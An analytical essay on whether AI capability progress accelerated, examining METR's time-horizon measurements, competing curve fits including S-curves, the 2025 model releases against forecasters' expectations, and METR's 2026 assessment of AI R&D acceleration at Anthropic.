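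Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are so unrealistic, and the sample of human testers so small and biased, that the benchmark is almost no guide to whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. This seems a fair warning about the level of the horizons, but it is less damaging to the trend. If every task length were wrong by the same factor, the whole line would move up or down without changing slope. Kwa and colleagues also scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as novelty or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on these and the less messy ones.

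However, those messier tasks were scored automatically too. One of the method's main authors acknowledged in a note for METR (2026) that anything a program can grade can also become practice material for reinforcement learning. METR's trend therefore can't separate a broad rise in ability from progress on the kind of task that companies train for. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evaluations with new tasks, some of which called for judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

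Errors that affect only the long tasks matter more for the question of acceleration because they change the slope. METR timed people successfully on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the other 26. In a March note, METR found that about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. Random errors partly cancel out, but a shared bias would not. If the estimates were 50% too high and inflated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by the same proportion, the model's true horizon would be 213 minutes, and the doubling time in the worked example would be 149 days instead of 113. Tom Cunningham of METR has warned that such a bias could lead METR to misjudge the degree of acceleration in 2025.

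*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, treated the human times as uncertain and accounted for failed human attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in human times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3. The analysis could not test whether stronger professionals had worked on the harder tasks. If they had, long tasks would look shorter than they are, and growth would look slower than it is.

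The small number of tasks is also a problem. Most of the frontier's progress in 2025 was in the range of one to four hours, and *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original set had only 14 tasks of that length. With so few tasks, a handful can change a result substantially. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, fell from 12 hours to about 7, almost entirely because of a few research-engineering problems.

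METR marks any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable. Only 5 of its 228 tasks are that long, so a strong model may fail too few tasks to show where its limit is. The central estimates for 2025 models are all well below 16 hours, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee 2026) reported a range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. It quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

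### Whether reliability kept up

The 80% horizon matters to anyone who wants to hand over work without checking it closely. In the original paper, it was 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizon but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days compared with 207 for the 50% horizon. METR still describes the two trends as very similar.

Some values from 2025 suggest that the 50% and 80% horizons diverged. *The Ineliminable Anchor* gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet an 80% horizon of about 20 minutes, a little over a third of its 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is 49 minutes, a sixth of its 50% horizon. Between the two releases, the 80% horizon doubled 1.3 times, little more than half as many times as the 50% horizon. The comparison is rough because the older model's figures come from the original tasks. If the gap is real, it would support the view that models in 2025 became impressive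 faster than they became dependable.

The fitting method gives good reason for doubt, though, because METR derives both horizons from one curve with only two adjustable numbers, so they are not independent measurements. If a model gets better at very hard tasks, the fitted curve may flatten, which can lower the 80% horizon even if the model does no worse on easier tasks. A few failures on very easy tasks also flatten the curve. METR tested this by counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success for Claude Opus 4.6. The model's 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

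METR also tried giving every model the same slope. Of the curves it compared, the shared-slope version best predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fitting, which suggests that much of the apparent variation in slope between models is noise. A shared slope makes the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons the same for every model, so the two trends cannot diverge. Under this constraint, Claude Opus 4.6's ratio falls from about 10 to about 5. Later models don't show a steadily widening gap either. In Metavert's figures, the ratio is about 4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and just under 6 for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, both from 2026.

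The level of the 80% horizon is even less certain than its trend. METR's alternative curves up to double it for recent models, whereas *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the published values are about ten times too high, because tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty and the hard ones lower reliability. According to that analysis, even an error that large would delay when models reach a given horizon by at most about a year, because it shifts the trend line without changing its slope.

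## Which curve fits, and what the 2026 measurements showed

Anyone forecasting 2026 from 2025 data had to choose a curve, and usually more than one fit. For example, four quite different curves fit a hypothetical index that reads 100, 104, 108, 115 and 122 at six-month intervals.

| Curve | Adjustable numbers | Largest miss, in points | Forecast two years after the last score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 1.8 | 143 |
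| Line with one bend | 4 | 0 | 150 |
| Ever-steeper curve (quadratic) | 3 | 0.5 | 165 |
| S-curve | 4 | 0.6 | 139 |

Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index can normally be wrong by two points, and with errors that large, they don't rule out any of the four curves. But the quadratic climbs without limit, while the S-curve levels off at 142, with the last two scores on its steepest part.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), one of the two that Epoch AI applied to the 2024 bend in its index, penalises the bent line's extra numbers. For n data points, k adjustable numbers and a sum of squared misses S, it is

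BIC = n ln(S/n) + k ln n,

and the lower value wins. With 15 frontier models, a bend adds two numbers and so costs 2 ln 15, or about 5.4. The bend has to reduce the squared misses by about 30% to be worth that.

Cross-validation instead fits each curve to the earlier data and checks which one better predicts the later data. When fitted to the first four scores above, the straight line predicts 119 for the fifth and the quadratic predicts 122.75. The actual score is 122, so the quadratic's prediction is closer. Neither method can detect a ceiling that has not yet begun to slow the growth in scores.

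### Epoch AI's eight curves

Epoch AI's April 2026 study relied mainly on cross-validation. For each of its four measures, it compared eight candidate trends: a single line, a line with an optional bend, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and five curves that keep getting steeper. The gentlest of the five curves bends only logarithmically, and the most extreme is a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

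Epoch AI fitted every curve to METR's horizons for models released by January 2024 and measured how far each curve's predictions were from the later models' horizons. It then added one more model and repeated the test. It had decided in advance to judge the curves on their errors over the next six months, a period meant to be long enough to test a real forecast but short enough for the limited data. It also dropped data points to see whether a different curve would then predict best.

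The two separate lines predicted best on every measure except WeirdML, and the estimates of a jump and a two to three times faster pace for reasoning models come from that fit. However, several of the ever-steeper curves did nearly as well on each of those three measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. Two straight lines would mean that the pace rose once and then held, while a steepening curve would mean that it was still rising during 2025.

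A slowdown could have appeared only as a flatter second line, because Epoch AI constrained all five smooth curves to bend upwards and did not include an S-curve. The study is therefore good evidence that progress sped up, but much weaker evidence about whether it would later level off. Hindsight also gave the separate lines some advantage, since by 2026 Epoch AI already knew that it was worth trying to separate reasoning models from the rest.

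### Whether the break came before reasoning models

An independent analysis of METR's data found that a bent line scored better than a straight one on BIC. It then repeatedly re-estimated the date of the bend, leaving out some of the frontier models each time. The median date was late April 2024, and 95% of the dates fell before mid-May. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, on 12 September. If the pace changed four months earlier, reasoning models don't seem to explain the change.

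The date is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because a bent line cannot jump. Suppose the measure really jumps by J points at some moment and then rises at a new pace p₂ instead of the old pace p₁. Extended backwards, the new line meets the old one

J / (p₂ − p₁)

years before the jump, and a continuous bent line will tend to put its bend near that crossing. With the index's gap of about 4.7 points and paces of 14 and 6 points a year, the lines cross about seven months before September 2024, in February. A bend in the spring is roughly what one would expect even if nothing had changed until September.

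Some models that did not write long chains of thought are still on the faster trend, which is better evidence for an earlier cause. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, was unusually good at programming for its time, and some observers suspected that Anthropic had already used reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. If so, this training could have sped up progress before any company sold a reasoning model, and long reasoning would be one of its results rather than the original cause. Developers have not published when they began such training, so the data cannot confirm this, but the data fit several changes during 2024 better than a single cause in September.

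### The case for an S-curve

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) challenged the exponential reading most directly in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*. They argued that METR's data supported a levelling-off about as well as continued exponential growth. They wanted to show how fragile the existing forecasts were. They did not claim to have a reliable forecast of their own, and they called continued exponential growth plausible.

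Their simplest model is an S-curve for the time horizon in minutes,

h(t) = C × σ(r(t − t₀)),

where C is the ceiling, r sets the steepness and t₀ is the turning point, after which growth in minutes slows. They fitted it to 15 frontier models on METR's original tasks, the last of them GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from 19 November 2025. The turning point came out at 6 June 2025, already in the past. The mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, which corresponds to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes.

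That date implies a ceiling of twice the horizon at the turning point, where σ equals one half. OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, released in April and July 2025, had horizons of roughly 100 minutes, which puts the ceiling near 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the fit and had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR had published that result more than six weeks before the paper appeared.

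This measurement is too noisy to refute the S-curve by itself, since METR's range for the model on its revised tasks started at 170 minutes. But the S-curve also fits earlier data poorly. If it has a ceiling of 200 minutes, has its inflection point on 6 June 2025 and passes through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes, it gives GPT-4 a horizon of about six seconds, while METR measured 5.4 minutes.

The fit allows an error that large because Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes. Missing GPT-4 by a factor of 50 is an error of only five minutes, so the fit depends almost entirely on the recent models. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which would make a factor of 50 a very large error. On that scale an S-curve grows at the rate r(1 − h/C), which falls as the horizon h rises, so its doubling time can only lengthen and it can't reproduce the speed-up of 2024.

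### Two technologies multiplied together

The paper's more elaborate model can. It splits ability into a base part, which covers pretraining and ordinary post-training, and a reasoning part:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

The reasoning term is zero for models without that training. Each part follows its own S-curve, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. Because the parts multiply, rapid growth in reasoning can keep the total rising while the base levels off, and the combination can look like a single exponential. The fitted turning points were 21 November 2024 for the base and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

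The version of this model with two S-curves had a mean squared error of 204, compared with 2,875 for the version with two exponentials. Ge and colleagues warn against reading much into such comparisons because they tested every model on the data used to fit it, their models have more parameters than METR's, and the fitting procedures differ.

This is the version worth testing, but data from 2025 could not test it because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. After that the two should separate quickly. If the base has nearly stopped improving, the reasoning part can at most roughly double the horizon from its June 2026 level. METR's trend since 2023 doubles the horizon in a little over four months, so a continued exponential would reach that limit by about the end of October.

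The paper also allows for a new breakthrough that starts another S-curve. That is historically reasonable, but it makes the underlying idea very hard to refute. Continued growth would count against the predicted date of the plateau, but it could always be attributed to a new technology.

On its results page, METR responds to S-curve fits in general by saying it sees no sign that exponential growth in the horizon has slowed. It also warns that the left side of an S-curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. The next table illustrates this with three invented curves that start at one minute and at first double once per period.

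| Periods elapsed | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 16 min | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Ceiling of 2,000 minutes | 16 min | 31 | 62 | 120 | 227 | 677 |
| Ceiling of 200 minutes | 15 min | 28 | 48 | 78 | 112 | 167 |

After six periods, the curve with a ceiling of 200 minutes reaches 48 minutes, and the one with a ceiling of 2,000 minutes reaches 62. METR's range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 32 to 106 minutes, which includes both values, so one such measurement is not enough to distinguish the curves.

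The warning is not a full answer to Ge and colleagues, who say the data had already passed the midpoint. If they were right, the fit would not rely only on the left side of the curve. The longer horizons that METR measured afterwards are the evidence against their claim.

### How the forecasts fared in 2026

Informed people expected a slowdown. In one forecast from early 2026, the doubling time would return to seven months during 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. In an informal poll, about a dozen METR staff gave an average probability of 68% that the horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and 29% that it would pass 32 hours.

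The next table starts from Claude Opus 4.5's corrected time horizon of 4.9 hours and applies the doubling times from METR's January revision to project the horizons of the next two notable Anthropic models.

| Model | Doubling every 196 days | Every 131 days | Every 89 days | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026) | 6.3 h | 7.2 h | 8.7 h | 12 h, range 5 to 66 |
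| Claude Mythos Preview (7 April 2026) | 7.9 h | 10.0 h | 13.9 h | too long to measure reliably |

Claude Opus 4.6 beat all three projections, but its range includes them all. Without the publicly available tasks, its horizon was about 7 hours, almost exactly on the 131-day line. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* placed it slightly above trend at a 50% success rate and on trend or slightly below at 80%. In May, METR published its result for an early version of Mythos Preview and, on the same day, added its warning about estimates above 16 hours. The time horizon therefore stopped being a precise test of the trend just when the interesting forecasts could be checked.

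These results are enough to reject the simple S-curve, which had a ceiling of 200 minutes. GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer on the revised tasks, and raising the ceiling by the same proportion would bring it only to about five hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a measured horizon of around six hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached more than twice the adjusted ceiling.

Mythos Preview looked like a further acceleration on one index but not on another. Todd reported that outside estimates put it on trend on Epoch AI's index, but Anthropic's own version showed about six months of progress in two months. Anthropic's index probably contains more programming and agent tasks than Epoch AI's. Todd thought the faster progress was most likely due to chance, Anthropic catching up with its rivals, or an unusually large training run that it could not keep repeating.

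Anthropic's attempts to measure the change show that estimates are unstable when the break is near the end of a series. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's pace rose by a factor of 1.9, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break one model later, at Claude Opus 4.6, the factor was 4.3. The next release, Claude Opus 4.7, was back on the old trend line. Through Opus 4.7, the record looked more like a one-off jump for one unusually large model than a new pace.

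By autumn, the frontier on Epoch AI's public index was still advancing at its 2025 pace. GPT-6 Astra led with 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 followed with 164, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The index fixes GPT-5 at 150, so the frontier gained 16 points in a little over a year, or about 13 to 14 a year. OpenAI calculated a slightly higher rate of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the index, the Russian technology site ixbt.com reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

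METR also found in its November update, which added much longer tasks, that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America. This is evidence against a plateau that began in mid-2026, although only a few months of data come after the date when the two-part model and the exponential start to give different predictions. The predicted slowdown had not arrived by November, but forecasts that allowed until 2027 could still prove correct. Those who said in 2025 that the faster pace would continue were right about 2026.

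### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The strongest evidence that the pace rose again comes from METR's study of one company, Anthropic. For eleven weeks between August and October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

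The main public measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which includes unreleased models. Scores on it since October 2025 had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR says the lower figure may mean that Anthropic's older scores are too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

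METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged the problem but said the redactions were needed to avoid giving competitors a road map.

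The result surprised some informed people. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that doubling the pace of progress would also require researchers' labour to become about ten times as productive. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes from more training computation and from better methods. If computation grows no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for the pace of overall progress to double. Finding better methods requires both labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, so that output grows with the square root of each, labour must become four to nine times as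 productive. Her estimate is above that range because good ideas also get harder to find.

Anthropic employees who used the best internal model estimated their own gain at about 12 times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This closely matches Cotra's calculation, but the match is only mildly reassuring. METR has found that software engineers greatly overestimate such gains, and Cotra's calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling, so it cannot be evidence that AI did.

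Sceptics accept most of the data but dispute the shape of the curve. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fit the points quite well. That would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one than METR's headline figure implies.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, argued in November 2026 that the 2024 break in the trend came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models show no speed-up that year. Their pace roughly doubled in late 2025, a year after OpenAI's models sped up. On this reading, each company sped up once, at different times, perhaps because Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later, and AI-assisted research would not be needed to explain either change.

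This account explains how Anthropic could double its pace while the overall frontier kept rising at 13 or 14 points a year. A company that starts behind can speed up a great deal before the frontier rises faster. The account also fits METR's view that causes other than AI mattered in late 2025. It is less useful for assessing METR's claim that AI assistance sustains the faster pace now, because most of the evidence for that claim is redacted.

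The two explanations lead to different predictions about other companies. If AI assistance is responsible, OpenAI should speed up a second time as its own agents improve. OpenAI's rate of 16.4 points a year is too close to Epoch AI's figure of 14 for the whole frontier to show a second speedup, especially since the two figures come from different versions of the index.

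## The releases of 2025 against what people had expected

In 2025, most people outside research groups judged progress by each new model rather than by fitted trend lines, usually comparing it with the model they had used the month before. The table lists the releases that drew the most attention, with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI's September 2026 table. The last column compares each model's score with the best score of any earlier release.

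| Model | Developer | Release date | ECI | Against the previous best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 27 February | 137.6 | −5.0 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April | 147.1 | +2.4 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 9 July | 146.9 | −0.6 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August | 150.0 | +2.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 November | 153.1 | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 24 November | 150.0 | −3.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 11 December | 153.3 | +0.2 |

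GPT-4.5 was the year's main test of larger-scale pretraining. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) called it the company's largest model and reported large gains over GPT-4o, the standard model at the time. Accuracy rose from 54% to 71% on the GPQA science questions and from 9% to 37% on a school mathematics contest. But o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI had released four weeks earlier, scored 80% and 87% on the same tests. Quartz reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called GPT-4.5 "giant" and "expensive" and warned that it would not lead on benchmarks.

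GPT-4.5 was much better than o3-mini at other tasks. It answered 62.5% of a set of short factual questions correctly, against 15% for o3-mini, and completed 33% of a set of freelance programming jobs, against 11%. On the index it scored 8 points above the latest GPT-4o. So the extra pretraining produced a better model, and people were disappointed largely because reasoning models had already reached that level more cheaply. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer service within months. Leech's *AI in 2025* presumes that cost was the reason, and notes that nine months after release the model was still in the top five on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers.

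xAI apparently used Grok 4 to test how far the other approach, reinforcement learning, would scale. Leech thinks its benchmark results are excellent but its abilities are the most uneven of any model. The last three releases in the table came within 23 days of each other. Claude Opus 4.5 only matched GPT-5 on the index, but its time horizon on METR's original software tasks was about twice as long, so people who used models mainly for programming had reason to see a bigger improvement than the index shows.

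### Why GPT-5 looked small

People had waited for GPT-5 for more than two years. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* recounts the delays. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2024 that the project was late and straining OpenAI's computing capacity. Altman offered GPT-4.5 as a stopgap in February, then postponed GPT-5 again in April and released o3 and o4-mini instead. By August he was promising that even free users would have the equivalent of PhD-level intelligence.

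Many of the problems at GPT-5's launch had little to do with its best model's ability. GPT-5 was a group of models, some quick and some that reasoned at length, with a router that chose between them. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) reports that the router broke for part of a day and sent hard questions to the quick model, which was not much of an advance. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5 ranked first on the combined index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but at its lowest it ranked below GPT-4.1, released in April. OpenAI had also removed its older models without warning, and soon had to restore them. Altman admitted that the company had "totally screwed up" the launch (Roytburg, 2025).

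*New Scientist* wrote that GPT-5's modest gains suggested AI progress was slowing, and the *Financial Times* asked whether AI was hitting a wall. The computer scientist Cal Newport made the fullest case for a slowdown in the *New Yorker*, and he summarises it in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* He argues that GPT-3 and GPT-4 improved so much because of larger pretraining runs, but that further increases stopped bringing similar gains. Companies then turned to post-training, which he compares to tuning a car they had already built. He expects post-training to improve products and scores on particular tests, but not to produce more large leaps. The AI critic Gary Marcus told him that few companies found the models of 2025 much more useful than those of 2024.

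Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* replied that the critics had made an unfair comparison, measuring GPT-4 against models that were years older and GPT-5 against rivals a few months old. When Obsolete asked the *New Scientist* journalist which benchmarks he had in mind, he named a general-knowledge test on which GPT-3 scored 44% and GPT-4 86%, and a coding test on which they scored 0% and 67%. GPT-5 could not have matched those gains, because at most 14 points remained on the first test and 33 on the second. On SWE-bench Verified, a harder programming test, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.8% of the problems and GPT-5 65%.

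METR's time horizons have no maximum score, so they can be used to compare gains across generations of models. Epoch AI calculated that the horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The first gain is 5.2 doublings in 34 months, or one every 6.6 months, and the second is 4.6 doublings in 29 months, or one every 6.2 months. The pace was therefore about the same, or slightly higher, although Obsolete interpreted similar figures as a relative slowdown. METR later revised its tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon and lowered GPT-4's, so the second gain was probably larger than it seemed in August.

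On the index, GPT-5 scored 3 points above o3, released less than four months earlier, but 24 points above GPT-4, released 29 months earlier. At the older pace of 6 points a year, the gain over GPT-4 would have been only about 14 points.

The critics were right that GPT-5 was not far ahead of its rivals. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford found the model level with Gemini and Grok on GPQA, behind Grok 4 on the ARC-AGI visual puzzles, and on trend for FrontierMath. At 14 points a year, the trend for reasoning models implied a gain of about 4.3 points over o3, but GPT-5 gained 2.9. Given the range for o3's score, the true gain could be anywhere from 1.5 to 4.7 points, which is compatible with the trend or a modest shortfall, but not with the leap OpenAI had led people to expect.

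### Frequent releases make smaller steps

The gain from one release to the next is the pace of progress multiplied by the time between them. If two companies both progress at 14 points a year, the one that releases a model every year gains 14 points with each release, and the one that releases every three months gains 3.5.

Releases became much more frequent. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. After Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks. At 14 points a year, the frontier rises 1.9 points in seven weeks, close to the 2.0 points by which the median record-setting model of 2025 raised it.

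Model names also affected how the releases compared with expectations. OpenAI could have given the name GPT-5 to o3, which it announced in December 2024 with double-digit gains on some of the hardest tests in mathematics, programming and science. According to Obsolete, o3 would have seemed worthier of the name. If OpenAI had done that, the model it released in August 2025 would have been an update to GPT-5, and people wouldn't have compared it with the leap to GPT-4.

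None of this shows that progress was fast. Small steps could also come from slow progress, and the only way to tell is to divide the size of each step by the time it took.

### Why models stopped getting bigger

GPT-5 was also a poor test of whether larger training runs still worked. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5, whereas earlier whole-number generations had each used about 100 times more than the one before. GPT-5 was therefore weak evidence for Marcus's claim, made after the launch, that nobody honest could still believe that "pure scaling" would lead to AGI.

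Epoch AI's explanation is that companies used to spend about 100 times as much on computation for pretraining as for post-training, and that the reasoning methods of late 2024 made post-training far more productive. Tripling post-training then helped at least as much as tripling pretraining, at a small fraction of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a company get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In its illustration, a model that needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could be matched with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. The figures are rough, and the saving varies by benchmark.

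This explains how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with less computation, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself and get an even better model. Epoch AI's explanation is mostly that OpenAI lacked time. Post-training on that scale takes many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and many good practice tasks, which OpenAI did not yet have. Anthropic's models were meanwhile beating OpenAI's at coding, and OpenAI would have lost customers by waiting longer. OpenAI saved computation only on the final training run. Including experiments, it probably used more computation to develop GPT-5 than it did to develop GPT-4.5, since its projected research computing budget rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

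Vladimir Nesov puts more weight on hardware, and Leech's *AI in 2025* adopts his analysis. For a model to answer quickly, its adjustable numbers have to fit in the fast memory of a group of closely linked chips. The standard server of 2024 linked eight Nvidia H100 chips, which had 0.64 terabytes of this memory in total. Nesov guesses that GPT-4.5 had six to eight trillion adjustable numbers. At one byte each, seven trillion would fill eleven of those servers, and the text of users' conversations can need as much memory again. A model can be spread over many servers, but the slower links between them make every answer slower and more expensive.

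The price of GPT-4.5 is consistent with this. At launch, OpenAI charged 15 times as much per token (a word or fragment of a word) for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o. Lockwood (2026), in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, infers that GPT-4.5 needed about 15 times as many chips, assuming that OpenAI's profit margin on it was no higher and that GPT-4o was sized to fit on one eight-chip server. Both calculations rest on guesses about secret designs, so their rough agreement is only mild support.

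The same shortage would have held back reasoning training. Reinforcement learning requires running the model over and over, so a model that is slow to run is also slow to train. Nvidia's newer racks link 72 chips and have 13.7 terabytes of memory, enough for a model with seven trillion parameters, but few were running in early 2025. Nesov thought that models with several trillion parameters became practical only in late 2025, at first only for Google and Anthropic, with OpenAI following during 2026. He expected Nvidia's customers to wait until late 2028 for the next jump, to about 30 trillion, though Google might make it in late 2026 with its own chips.

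Epoch AI is less sure that running costs mattered much, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it, which means training a smaller, cheaper model to imitate the large one. The two accounts are compatible, because scarce hardware is one reason experiments on a large model take so long.

Pausing the growth in model size was a reasonable choice under the conditions of 2025, and it did not prove that pretraining had stopped working. Newport was right that companies had changed course, but the evidence suggests they had found a cheaper way to improve models at least as well as it suggests that pretraining had reached a dead end. By one estimate, the computation used for post-training was growing tenfold every four months. Starting from a hundredth of the computation used for pretraining, it would match pretraining in eight months, and further growth would then require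 a larger total budget. Epoch AI thought this rate could not last much more than a year, and that companies would return to larger training runs once the cheap gains ran out.

### What release dates hide

Public releases are an imperfect record of what companies could do at a given time, partly because most people didn't use the best public versions. Companies saved money by routing questions to small models, limiting how long models reasoned, and storing model weights less precisely. Researchers usually test models at high settings, so the best benchmark scores could rise while free users noticed little change.

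Delays also shift progress from one year to another. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but released it in April 2025. If we counted its score of 147.1 as the frontier at the end of 2024, the index would have risen by 20.9 points in 2024 and by 8.0 in 2025, instead of 16.5 and 12.4. That overcorrects, because the released model differed slightly from the one OpenAI had announced. OpenAI had reported about 24% on FrontierMath, but the best score Epoch AI measured for the released o3 was about 19%. Backdating only o3 would also be unfair, because companies were holding back other models at the end of 2025.

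Experimental reasoning models excelled in the summer 2025 international olympiads in mathematics and informatics, and in the ICPC, a programming contest for university teams, while keeping to the time limits for human contestants. Leech reports that OpenAI's model was supposedly an ordinary language model with extra reinforcement learning. He suspects that these models were enormously expensive to run, and suggests that this may have been the first time the most capable model stayed unreleased for five months.

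The delay between building a model and releasing it affects the measured pace only if it changes, since a constant delay moves every point on the chart by the same amount. At 14 points a year, releasing models three months sooner after finishing them would give the public frontier a one-time gain of 3.5 points, even if progress in the laboratory were no faster. Obsolete says the delay did shrink after GPT-4, as competition grew. The olympiad models suggest it may have lengthened again in 2025, in which case the released models understate that year's progress. Nobody outside the companies has the dates needed to calculate the net effect.

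### What forecasters had predicted

The AI 2025 survey shows what people had expected more precisely than complaints about GPT-5 do. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the survey, which collected predictions from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares those predictions with the results. The last column of the table divides the actual gain by the gain the median forecaster expected, so 1.0 means the two were equal.

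| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Actual ÷ expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
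| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 2.3 |

Forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The benchmark results of 2025 therefore roughly matched or exceeded the predictions of a group that expected fast progress, which makes it hard to argue that progress had stalled. This is weaker evidence that progress was accelerating, because many forecasters were extrapolating trends that were already steep.

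The near-perfect median forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the reported record rose from 2% to about 24%. The median of the forecasts made before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median of those made after it was about 10% too high, so the errors offset each other when the two groups were combined. The other comparisons are also imperfect, because the RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven problems and the maintainers of OSWorld changed most of its tasks in July.

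Some of the errors have plausible explanations. On Cybench, several forecasters assumed that companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. They also started from too low a figure, because the organisers didn't know that a US government institute had already measured 45% for o1. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters expected companies to train hard for the test because they advertised it so heavily, and Epoch AI is slightly puzzled that scores weren't closer to 90%.

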